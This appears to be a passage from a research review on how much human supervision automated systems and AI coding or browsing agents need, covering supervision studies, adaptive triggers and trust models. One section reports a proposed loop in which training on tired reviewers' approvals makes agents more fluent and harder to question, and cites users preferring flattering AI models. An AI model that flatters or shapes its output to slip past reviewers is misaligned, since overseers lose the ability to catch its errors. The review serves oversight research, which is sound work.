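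Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do. In the harder session, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning aid. The smallest drop was for the most automated aid, software that acted by itself.

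One planning aid highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, people using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which queued for as long as those of people who had only a table of text. A designer who had used the quality of the software's advice to work out how many drones an operator could run would have got the wrong answer.

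With only three people for each aid, the exact percentages mean little, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against applying them elsewhere. The calculation is also circular, because predicting how many drones an operator can handle requires knowing the waiting at that number. Waiting increases with the number of drones, and everyone in the study supervised four. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present their result as a more cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

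Interaction time is no easier to observe, because most of it is spent thinking. Software can record when an operator clicks on a drone, but not when she has remembered what it was doing. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore used the formula in reverse, calculating interaction effort from the measured fan-out and the time robots stayed active. One way to measure fan-out is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are working at any moment. This is a sensible way to compare two interfaces, but a designer has to have people run the systems to find out how many one person can run.

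### What makes a task complex

More hopefully, the maze experiment leaves open the possibility that the best amount of supervision may vary with complexity in a regular way. If so, a designer could measure the complexity of each new setting and calculate the neglect time from a formula. The neglect time would differ between settings, but she could still fix it in advance.

This would require a measure of complexity that works in settings nobody has tried yet, and researchers define complexity in several ways. Olsen and Goodrich used the density of obstacles, so making the robot's world larger does not make it more complex unless the obstacles are closer together. Crandall combined junctions and clutter. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021) lists other kinds from earlier research: how many separate actions a task requires,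 how closely the actions depend on each other's order and timing, and how much the situation changes during the task. It also distinguishes the complexity of a task from how complex it seems to the person doing it.

These definitions can rank the same two jobs in opposite orders. Renaming a function in 400 files takes many trivial actions. Correcting one line of the payment code takes a single action, but the right correction may depend on a refund policy that nobody has written down. The renaming is more complex if complexity means the number of actions, but the correction is more complex if it means the number of things the developer has to understand together.

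Definitions of complexity differ because people want complexity to predict difficulty, and difficulty depends on who is doing the task. Crandall notes that the same world may be complex for a robot with one set of abilities and simple for a robot with another. A measure that leaves out the robot's abilities will therefore predict badly for some robots. But if researchers call a task complex because the robot does it badly, they cannot use complexity to predict that the robot will do it badly.

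Crandall's own measure partly has this problem. He estimated clutter from changes in the robot's direction, speed and sonar readings, so a robot that became confused and turned back and forth could raise its own complexity score. Also, in the middle of the complexity range, performance while an operator was helping a robot hardly changed as complexity increased, and at some points it rose slightly. Clutter alone gave a neater pattern than clutter and junctions together, but it would have left out junctions, which plainly make navigation harder.

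Olatunji and colleagues tested whether the better way to control a robot changes as a task becomes more complex. Twenty people played a carer visiting an older person's home through a robot with a camera and a screen. They either steered the robot, which slowed down near obstacles, or chose a destination and let it find the way. The simple task was to find the resident, exchange greetings and drive back. The complex task had six steps, including checking for objects that could cause a fall and seeing whether the kitchen tap was running.

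| | Steering the robot | Robot finds its own way |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of success, simple task (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.32 |
| Own rating of success, complex task (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Finished everything, simple task | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Finished everything, complex task | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

On the simple task, people rated their own performance higher and were less frustrated when they had more automation. On the complex task, the same was true when they had less. But the number who finished hardly differed, and the small differences ran opposite to the ratings. A designer who relied on the ratings would automate the simple task more than the complex one, while one who counted finished tasks would have little reason to prefer either level of automation.

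Participants who let the robot find its own way could take over the steering at any time, which makes the comparison less clear. Twelve did, nine of them during the complex task, for reasons such as the robot getting stuck or not knowing what it was doing. Their reasons for changing the division of work came up only while the robot was moving.

### Failures that nobody can list

Designers usually have to decide on supervision before they have seen a system in its real setting. Hancock and Scallen argued in 1996 that function allocation is "chronically underspecified". In their view, designers never know enough about the situation, at any point in the design process, to describe every task and assign it to the person or the machine. A year later, Hancock opposed the claim that designers can never allocate functions rationally. The two positions are compatible, because a designer can make a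 reasonable choice with incomplete information if she expects to revise it.

Cummings offers a way to tell where the missing information matters most. She starts from three kinds of behaviour distinguished by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, adds a fourth, and plots them against uncertainty:

- **Skill** is practised, almost automatic control, such as holding an aircraft on its heading.
- **Rules** are procedures, such as looking up what to do when an engine light comes on.
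- **Knowledge** is working out a plan when no procedure fits. In 2009, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 had to decide whether to try for an airport or land on the Hudson River.
- **Expertise** is the judgment that people acquire by using their knowledge in very different and uncertain conditions.

Cummings considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, provided that the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if engineers have tested the rules well. For other tasks, she wants people and computers to work together. Her approach is more useful than the Fitts list because it considers the conditions as well as the task.

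Conditions can change a task from one kind to another without warning. Keeping an airliner in level flight is usually a matter of skill, and an autopilot does it better than a person. In 2009, ice caused the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 to give false readings. The pilots then had to work out what was happening, could not cope with the uncertainty, and crashed. A level of supervision chosen from the task alone would have suited nearly every flight except that one.

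Like the entries in the Fitts list, the framework's limits on what computers can do are out of date. In 2014, Cummings placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", but coding agents now diagnose bugs. A rule from 2014 that people must do all the diagnosis would have lasted about a decade, which also counts against fixing the amount of supervision in advance. Her view that such systems will never have "closed-form solutions", meaning exact answers from a formula, does not depend on what computers can do, because she bases it on the number of variables and on human goals that keep changing.

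Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything a flexible AI agent might do. They add that thoroughly testing agents that take many steps costs far more than testing systems that give a single answer, and more than most organisations could afford. They conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works.

When failures are common enough to count, knowing how often they happen can replace a list of them. The rate of rare, grave failures is hard to estimate because so few are observed.

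Suppose that reviewing one of the agent's changes takes the developer 2 minutes and catches half of all grave errors, and that a grave error leads to 10,000 lost minutes. If a proportion *p* of the changes contain one, a review saves 0.5 × 10,000 × *p* = 5,000*p* minutes on average. Reviewing is worthwhile when 5,000*p* > 2, which means more than one change in 2,500 contains a grave error. The developer would want good evidence that *p* is lower than that before she stops reviewing.

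If an agent has probability *p* of making a grave error in each change, the chance that it makes *n* changes without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. After *n* changes without a grave error, its supervisor can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. To be that confident that *p* is below one in 2,500, she needs 7,500 changes without a grave error. At ten changes a day, that would take 750 working days, or about three years. By then she will probably have a different agent, and the old agent's record may be little evidence of how often the new one makes grave errors.

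A company could collect the evidence faster, since a thousand developers who each accept ten changes a day would produce 10,000 changes daily. But the total mixes different kinds of work. Suppose that 1% of the changes are to payment software, where one in 100 is gravely wrong, and that the other 99% are harmless. The company's overall rate is one in 10,000, well below the threshold, so it might tell everyone to stop reviewing. The payment team would then save 2 minutes of review per change but lose an average of 50 minutes per change to errors.

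The company can avoid this by keeping separate records for separate kinds of work, but only if it knows which differences matter. Payments are an obvious category, but code that nobody has touched since a former employee wrote it may be just as dangerous, and someone would have to think of tracking it separately.

### The supervisor changes too

So far, the operator's interaction time and chance of catching an error have been treated as fixed. This is unrealistic, partly because of Bainbridge's irony of automation, that operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more. Her 1983 paper adds that designers automate what they can and leave the rest, an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks, to operators. Another irony is that operators have to monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

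Cummings reports that it is very hard for anyone to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose awareness when they are overloaded or bored, so this danger does not simply fall as a system becomes more reliable. A developer may become exhausted if an agent needs her every five minutes, but if it needs her only once a month, she may be thinking about something else when it does.

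Reliable systems can keep the people who supervise them from becoming experts. Cummings compares two pilots with the same thousands of flight hours, and considers the one who has dealt with many system failures more of an expert than the one who has never had a system fail. A record of smooth operation, which looks like a reason to supervise less, may therefore also mean that the supervisor has never practised handling failures.

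Mitchell and colleagues call their version of this argument "oversight degrades the overseer". Experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work. Developers also become less familiar with the code they review, which makes even simple problems hard to find.

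A decline in the reviewer's attention can outweigh an improvement in the agent. Suppose (with invented figures) that 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and the developer catches 80% of the faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty and 10 get past her. A year later the agent is better and only 2% of its changes are faulty, but she has stopped reading closely and catches only 40% of the faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 20 are now faulty and 12 get past her. Someone setting a review policy from last year's catch rate would have expected 4.

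Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent could also become harder to supervise. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on her approvals could produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which are harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and support its separate steps, for example with studies in which users preferred AI models that flattered them. Evidence for the separate steps is weaker than direct evidence of the whole loop would be.

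A critic could answer that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between the tools is real, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Some of their evidence also has little to do with supervision, such as a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity.

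Supervisors plausibly get worse at some skills and better at others. The developer may get worse at finding bugs by hand and better at guessing which of the agent's changes are suspicious. Fixing the amount of supervision in advance depends less on which effect is larger than on whether anyone can predict the balance. If every developer's skills changed in the same way, a manual could require a review of every change for the first three months and of every third change afterwards. Nobody has measured such a pattern, and it would have to hold for different people and after each update to the agent.

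Approval records alone are not enough to determine the curve. If the developer rejected 20% of the agent's proposals in January and 5% in June, the agent may have improved, or she may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for further signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a supervisor who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are also ambiguous, because someone who has learned where to look reviews faster and asks less too.

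They also recommend planting known errors. If the developer caught 8 of 10 planted errors in January and 3 of 10 in June, the change is probably in her. Planting errors may also make people more alert, as the rise in catches between the two rounds of the coding experiment suggests. That is a drawback for a researcher but could help an employer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

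### Where a fixed amount does work

None of this prevents people from fixing the amount of supervision in some settings, and they have done so successfully for decades. Cummings gives several examples of automation that needs little judgment from its supervisors:

- Autopilots keep aircraft on a set heading, altitude and speed for much longer than pilots can by hand.
- Driverless trucks at mines shuttle between loading and unloading points at all hours and in all weather. They are so predictable that engineers have to add some variation, because otherwise the trucks follow exactly the same tracks and wear ruts in the road.
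- Much of the control of process plants, including nuclear reactors, is automatic, because engineers understand the physics and have sensors that report the plant's state accurately.

In each of these, the task is narrow, the machine can measure its own error, and the sensors are reliable. Engineers can also control much of the setting, as at a mine, or have a long record of operating in it. Cummings and Mitchell similarly write that high levels of automation are often best for the operator's workload when tasks need no flexible decisions and seldom fail. The developer can also decide once and for all not to read an agent's changes if the agent only reformats code and a program can confirm that the reformatted version behaves identically.

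These fixed amounts of supervision work only under the conditions they were set for. An autopilot's supervisors still need a plan for iced sensors, and a mine that lets other vehicles onto its roads has a new supervision problem. In such cases, it helps to specify in advance which conditions the arrangement covers and who takes over outside them.

A fixed amount of supervision can also be good enough without being the best. For failures that cause growing harm until somebody finds them, the checking-interval formula still gives a good interval when the estimated failure rate is moderately wrong. A developer whose agents fail between one and four times a week could pick one interval and lose little, but she could lose a great deal if the rate varied a hundredfold between projects.

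At the other extreme, some stakes are so high that the case for requiring approval hardly depends on the failure rate. If approving a request takes 2 minutes and an unwanted deletion of the customer database would cost a million, approval is worthwhile even if just one request in 100,000 is a mistake and she would catch only a quarter of the mistakes. No agent is likely to build a record that would justify dropping this requirement. She can therefore require approval for deletions from the first day and keep requiring it, even while the best way to supervise the agent's ordinary changes is undecided.

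## Adjusting supervision while the work is under way

If nobody can set the right amount of supervision in advance, the natural alternative is to adjust it during the work. The developer could leave her back-end agent alone while it makes routine fixes and watch it closely once it starts editing the payment code. Researchers call automation adaptable if the person decides when to adjust supervision, and adaptive if the system decides.

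Adaptable automation keeps the developer in control but adds to her work. She has to notice that an agent needs watching, or that she has too much to do, and then change the settings, which is hardest to find time for when she is busy.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied people who controlled uninhabited vehicles with a decision aid. People used the aid more accurately when it gave them more information about its advice, but letting them choose the amount was no better than giving them a fixed amount.

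Adaptive automation adjusts supervision for the human supervisor, but it can do so without her asking. She may then think an agent is still waiting for her approval when it has already begun to act without it.

### What can trigger a change

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the usual triggers as critical events, the operator's performance, signals from her body, models of the operator, and combinations of these. AI agents add another, the system's confidence in its own work. The developer could use several of them:

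- Event: the agent must ask before it deletes anything.
- Recent behaviour: the agent pauses if she has approved ten changes in a row within two seconds each.
- Measured workload: the agent holds its questions while her heart rhythm suggests that she is overloaded.
- Confidence: the agent asks when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold.

Events are the easiest triggers to detect, but designers have to foresee them, and an event trigger works the same way whether or not the person is coping. The other triggers depend on measuring the state of the person or the system, and researchers dispute whether measures of workload and trust are valid.

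Parasuraman and his co-authors tested a performance trigger in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets found by a drone, helped a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that had moved. They worked without help, with a program that recognised the drone's targets throughout the mission, or with the same program switched on only when they missed too many changes on the map.

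Constant help and help that came on only when needed both improved situation awareness and change detection and reduced workload. The as-needed help reduced workload and improved change detection more than the constant help did. This is good evidence for adaptive automation because the experiment compared it with a fixed amount of help, which many experiments don't do. The change-detection result is slightly biased toward the as-needed help because the same measure triggered that help, but the workload result does not have this problem.

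Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain waves instead. Twelve trainee air-traffic controllers wore electrodes while a program classified their workload as high or low, averaging over the last 30 seconds. When the program classified workload as high, the radar screen hid irrelevant aircraft and non-critical alarms. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time in calibration. Even so, the simplified screen appeared more often in heavy traffic, and the controllers reacted faster with it than without it (p = 0.045). Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068).

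The experiment had no group that used the simplified screen all the time, so it cannot show that the brain waves were needed. A stricter test would give a second group the same screen changes at the same moments, regardless of their own brain waves. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from the simpler screen rather than its timing.

### One trigger with opposite effects

Even a good trigger does not determine what should happen next. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and De Winter (2018) had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and change a CD six times during the drive. Drivers were classed as distracted when an eye tracker showed that they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds.

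In the backup arrangement, the driver steered and the machine took over when she was distracted. In the forced arrangement, the machine steered and gave the wheel back to her when she was distracted, to return her attention to the road. Cabrall and his colleagues found that carmakers commonly respond to inattentive drivers in this second way, although it sounds perverse.

| Median result | Driver always steers | Backup | Forced |
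|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane's centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from the lane's centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

The forced arrangement had the smallest average error, because the machine steered perfectly for 76% of the drive, but it also had the largest single errors. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 3.14 metres from the lane's centre is mostly in the next lane or off the road. A designer who wanted to minimise average error would choose the forced arrangement, and one who wanted to prevent crashes would choose the backup. Measuring distraction more accurately would not settle the choice, because the two designers disagree about the criterion.

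Part of the danger came from the handover itself. The physical wheel had no effect while the machine steered, so when the driver regained control, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's position. Engineers can prevent that jump, but during every switch, the person's understanding of the controls may not match how the machine is responding to them.

Drivers also looked away from the road more when they had the backup system, and some glanced back and forth so fast that the trigger never switched it on.

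Nobody drove with the machine steering throughout, so the backup's success does not show that adaptive automation works better than a fixed amount. In this simulator, constant automatic steering would have kept the car in the centre of its lane. The backup is worth having when the machine cannot be trusted to steer alone, but the experiment did not include any steering failures.

### A robot that asks for help

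A machine can also trigger a change in supervision by asking for help. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), a supervisor watched a simulated robot arm collect objects from grocery shelves while she kept a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked her to collect it with a joystick. She could also interrupt an attempt and take over.

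The robot succeeded 96% of the time if its path was clear and 75% if something blocked it. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 when the robot failed. Tracking the ball earned up to half a point.

Leaving the ball aside, an undisturbed attempt at a blocked object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. If the supervisor interrupts with probability *q*, the attempt is worth 1.25(1 − *q*), so the robot should ask whenever *q* is above 0.2. The robot therefore has to predict whether she will interrupt.

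To make that prediction possible, 11 students did 60 trials each and rated their trust in the robot after every trial. The fitted model multiplies the previous trust by 0.92 and adds an amount that depends on what happened. For a supervisor whose trust is 7 out of 10 and an object with a blocked path, the next value is:

| What happened | Next level of trust |
|---|---|
| Robot succeeded alone | 0.92 × 7 + 0.78 = 7.22 |
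| Robot asked for help | 0.92 × 7 + 0.52 = 6.96 |
| Supervisor interrupted | 0.92 × 7 − 0.12 = 6.32 |
| Robot failed | 0.92 × 7 − 0.43 = 6.01 |

Asking for help loses almost no trust, while a failure loses a whole point. In the model, supervisors were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low or when they were paying less attention to the ball, presumably because they were watching the robot. Under the resulting policy, which looks five trials ahead, the robot never asks for help if the path is clear. If the path is blocked, it asks when the supervisor's tracking is poor or her trust is low.

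Five new participants then worked with this robot and with one that always tried by itself. This time the robot estimated their trust during the task from their interruptions and tracking scores, rather than from their own ratings. The median score was 65.75 with the adaptive robot and 57 with the other, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The comparison was fair because always trying was the best policy the researchers could calculate for a robot that ignored its supervisor's state. But the sample was very small, and the adaptive robot did not do better with every participant.

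The advantage also depends on how outcomes are scored. If a failure lost 5 points instead of 4, an undisturbed attempt at a blocked object would be worth 2.25 − 1.25 = 1 point, the same as asking. The robot could then ask every time, and estimating trust would improve its choices by almost nothing. So whether a supervisor's trust is worth measuring can depend on how bad someone thinks it is to drop an object.

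### Trust that differs from person to person

Mangalindan and Srivastava used one trust model for everybody. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is reasonable. Their 51 participants supervised a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors while also solving subtraction problems. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

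Williams and his colleagues fitted models to each person's first session and used them to predict the second. About 59% of the participants gained and lost trust at similar speeds. Another 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the reverse. The models for these groups had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everybody. For the two smaller groups, these models also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because people reacted differently in their second session.

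This is useful if a system can tell which group a new supervisor belongs to, but less so if she changes groups as she gains experience. Two short sessions could not show whether supervisors do this. The researchers also did the fitting afterwards, from people's own reports, and left an estimator that runs inside the robots to future work. Until one exists, measuring trust means interrupting the supervisor with questions.

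Driving researchers are attempting something similar. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 20 drivers reported their trust and workload as they passed through construction zones. The automation never made a mistake, so the data don't show how trust changes after a failure, when the estimate would be most useful.

### Returning to work that an agent has done

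A trigger that calls the supervisor at the right moment can still fail, because she first has to understand the situation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* measured part of this delay. When automation missed a conflict, people who had been working with a higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than people who had been working with a lower degree.

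A person supervising an AI agent may return after minutes or hours to a long record of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. Users can edit the agent's plan, leave the agent to work, take over the browser at any time, and approve actions that the agent could not undo. The system shows a log of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

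In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, because the aquarium's website shows the residents' price only to people who tick a box. Only two users noticed this assumption. For a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family lived in the state. A rule requiring the agent to consult the user before irreversible actions would miss both assumptions, since looking up a price changes nothing.

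The researchers then built a new interface that listed each requirement of the task with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and listed the agent's assumptions separately. Each item linked to the relevant part of the log. Twelve other employees each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the standard log for four and the new interface for four.

| | Standard log | New interface |
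|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and her colleagues report. The new interface saved time, but people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the standard log. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface.

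The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. They reflected the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a tick. A trigger based on the agent's confidence has the same weakness, because it stays off when the agent doesn't notice its mistake.

With only 12 participants, the study cannot rule out a sizeable effect on accuracy in either direction. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and software might write worse ones. Many participants could check answers by doing the task themselves in a browser, but several said they would not bother to do this in everyday life.

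Asking users more questions would reveal some of the agent's assumptions. Users in the first study liked the agent's questions, and two wanted them gathered into one interruption. But Grunde-McLaughlin and her colleagues expect that asking about every decision would overburden people, and they leave the threshold for interrupting to future work. Policies that calculate when to ask require an estimate of how serious a wrong assumption would be, and the agent had not identified the family's address as important.

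### When a rough trigger is good enough

Defenders of adaptive automation can reply that a fixed amount of supervision also depends on uncertain measurements and someone's choice of criterion. A trigger therefore only has to work better than the best fixed amount, even if it is inaccurate.

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 changes an agent makes are faulty. A review takes the developer 5 minutes and always finds the fault, and a fault that gets through takes up *M* minutes of her time. For every 100 changes, she spends 10*M* minutes if she reviews none and 500 minutes if she reviews them all. If she reviews a fixed share at random, the total is always between the two.

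A trigger that is right 75% of the time, like the brain-wave classifier, would flag 7.5 of the 10 faulty changes and 22.5 of the 90 sound ones. She would then review 30 changes and let 2.5 faults through, for a total of 150 + 2.5*M* minutes. This is better than reviewing nothing if *M* is above 20 and better than reviewing everything if *M* is below 140. At *M* = 60, the total is 300 minutes with the trigger, compared with 600 for no reviews and 500 for reviewing everything.

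The calculation assumes that a triggered review takes no longer than a planned one. If the developer has to stop other work and remember what the agent was doing, the range shrinks quickly.

| Time for each triggered review | Cost of a missed fault at which the trigger is best |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 to 140 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 to 80 minutes |
| 15 minutes | none |

A rough trigger is therefore most useful when mistakes do moderate harm and switching causes little disruption. The evidence fits this fairly well. The controllers' classifier was often wrong, but a false alarm only simplified their screen for a while. In the reconnaissance mission, people kept doing the same tasks when the target recogniser came on, and the adaptive version worked better than the constant one.

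The signal for an adjustment can also be simple. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* found that a car that responded more strongly to the steering wheel was harder to keep in its lane on straight roads and easier in curves. The car's location shows which kind of road it is on, so the car could change the setting without estimating the driver's state of mind.

Broader reviews are also favourable. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. O'Hara and Higgins's *Adaptive Automation* (2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that it improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The review also found, from limited research, that it helped operators recognise and recover from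 automation failures.

Reviewing every change remains better for the payment code, where a missed fault is very costly. The developer could use a rough trigger for the game prototype, where a missed fault sets her back an hour, as long as she can pick up the agent's work again in a few minutes.

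## Research proposed to close the gap

A developer deciding whether a rough trigger is good enough needs to know how bad a missed fault and an interruption would each be for her, and how often each will happen. Some researchers propose estimating this by simulating the work before anyone builds the system. Others propose testing people and AI together, training a general model of human behaviour, or collecting records from real use. Most of these proposals offer measures and a few offer a model, but almost none offers an optimality criterion.

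### Simulating the work before anyone builds the system

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, engineers who worked together at Georgia Tech, wanted designers to compare function allocations at the design stage. Their framework, Work Models that Compute, starts from a list of every action the job requires, whoever does it. Each action reads or changes something in the environment and has a rule for when it must happen next. For example, somebody has to check the distance to the next waypoint more often as the aircraft gets closer.

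The designer then divides the actions between person and machine, which creates new actions. For example, if the machine controls the altitude but the pilot is responsible for the result, the pilot has to monitor the machine. A program runs the full list of actions in a simulation of the pilot, automation and aircraft, and counts the resulting events.

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) describes eight things that a designer can assess in this way:

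- workload, estimated from the number and length of the person's actions;
- coherence, or how many functions belong wholly to the person or wholly to the machine;
- mismatches, where the machine performs a function but the person answers for the outcome;
- interruptions of the person by the machine;
- time that the machine spends beyond its operating limits;
- stability, or how many of her own actions the person could predict;
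- how far the allocation lets her adapt her way of working to the situation;
- performance of the mission, such as the time to land and the number of traffic restrictions broken.

Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* reports the group's main test, a NASA project that simulated a Boeing 747 descending into Los Angeles. The project compared four allocations of work between pilot and automation. In the most automated, air-traffic instructions go straight into the flight computer. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and types them in. In the mixed one, the computer follows the route while the pilot sets the descent targets. In the mostly manual one, the pilot sets all the autopilot's targets. The project simulated each allocation under every combination of ten flight variants, three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits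 on how many things a pilot can do at once, for a total of 360 flights.

| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no limit on how many at once | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Share of functions belonging wholly to one side | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

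The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most to do, although it looks like a compromise. She had to set the descent by hand and also watch the computer steer.

No allocation was best at keeping to the traffic restrictions. When the controller cleared the aircraft to descend late, it broke fewer restrictions under the two more manual allocations, because the pilot could directly order a steep descent. In an unexpected tailwind, it broke fewer under the two more automated ones, because the computer corrected the flight path continuously.

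The late-descent result depends on the programmers' assumption that the pilot would not notice that the flight computer limited how fast the aircraft could descend. A real pilot who noticed could change the setting, and the advantage of the manual allocations might disappear. The simulation is still useful because it forces designers to state such assumptions, which they can then check with pilots.

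Oddly, in the tailwind with the mostly manual allocation, the most careful style of pilot broke more restrictions than the less careful ones. Johnson suggests that the wind brought the aircraft to its next altitude early, and the simulated controller's next scripted instruction came too late to be useful, though a real controller might have spoken sooner.

The main doubt is whether real pilots behave like the simulated one. Johnson recommends comparing the results with those of human pilots in a simulator, which the project had not done. The simulated pilot keeps one style of behaviour for the whole flight and never forgets a task after an interruption, and programmers have to write its response to every surprise in advance. To model the developer this way, they would have to enter how often she notices a fault that passes the tests, which is one of the things she wants to find out.

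Researchers have since extended the framework to other kinds of work. *Demonstration of the "Work Models that Compute" Simulation Framework* (IJtsma, Ma and colleagues, 2018) mentions studies of air-traffic management and spacecraft operations, and describes additions that represent robots' movements and failures. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) uses a network to analyse ways for people and robots to share work.

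The framework supplies measures and a model of each job, but the designer must choose the criterion. The 2014 paper warns that its measures may conflict, and in the table the most automated allocation requires the fewest actions but has the most mismatches.

### The National Academies' agenda

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out a research agenda with the US Air Force mainly in view. The first three research objectives in its chapter on design and measurement are:

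- Develop methods for designing and testing human-AI teams, including tests at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do.
- Work out what designers should require of a system that uses machine learning. This includes how much uncertainty is acceptable, what new tasks an unreliable AI creates for people, and how to map the limits of both.
- Form research teams that combine computer science, human factors, systems engineering and the study of organisations and society.

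The committee had seen designers neglect the setting in which people would use an AI system. In controlled tests, one program for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered why only by going there.

In a 2021 briefing, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation, and proposed a way to sort the measures that military evaluators would need.

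The agenda would mainly supply measures and methods. Its question about acceptable uncertainty comes close to asking for an optimality criterion, but the committee left the answer to future research. Since then, new benchmarks have given researchers more ways to score a person and an AI together, which serves the first objective. But they do not establish how much uncertainty a supervisor should accept, and they mostly simulate the setting and the people.

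### Testing the person and the AI together

AI developers usually compare their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that the AI does alone. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers developers towards replacing people. They want developers to also report how well people work with a new model. They cite research showing that making an AI as accurate as possible can make a human-AI team less useful, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

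Their measures cover the team's results, the effects on the person (such as learning, mental effort and sense of control), and how well the person and the system communicate and recover from mistakes. To limit the cost, they would first screen models on ordinary benchmarks, then test them with simulated people, and bring in real participants only for systems close to release.

A proposed first experiment would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source software: a developer alone, an AI alone, both working at the same time, and both working at different times. Researchers would record how many problems were solved in each condition, how long the work took, and whether developers were right to accept or override the AI. They would also test the developers without help before and after the experiment to see whether their own skills had changed.

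The proposed study would fill two gaps in the evidence. It includes a condition in which the AI works alone, which was missing from the studies behind most of the generative-AI results in *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. It also tests directly for skill loss. The study is still only a plan and has no results.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built and ran *HAS-Bench*, a benchmark of 397 tasks in coding, research, bargaining, and customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the person, who can take part in three ways: answering questions (clarification), commenting on work in progress (feedback), and approving or blocking actions (control).

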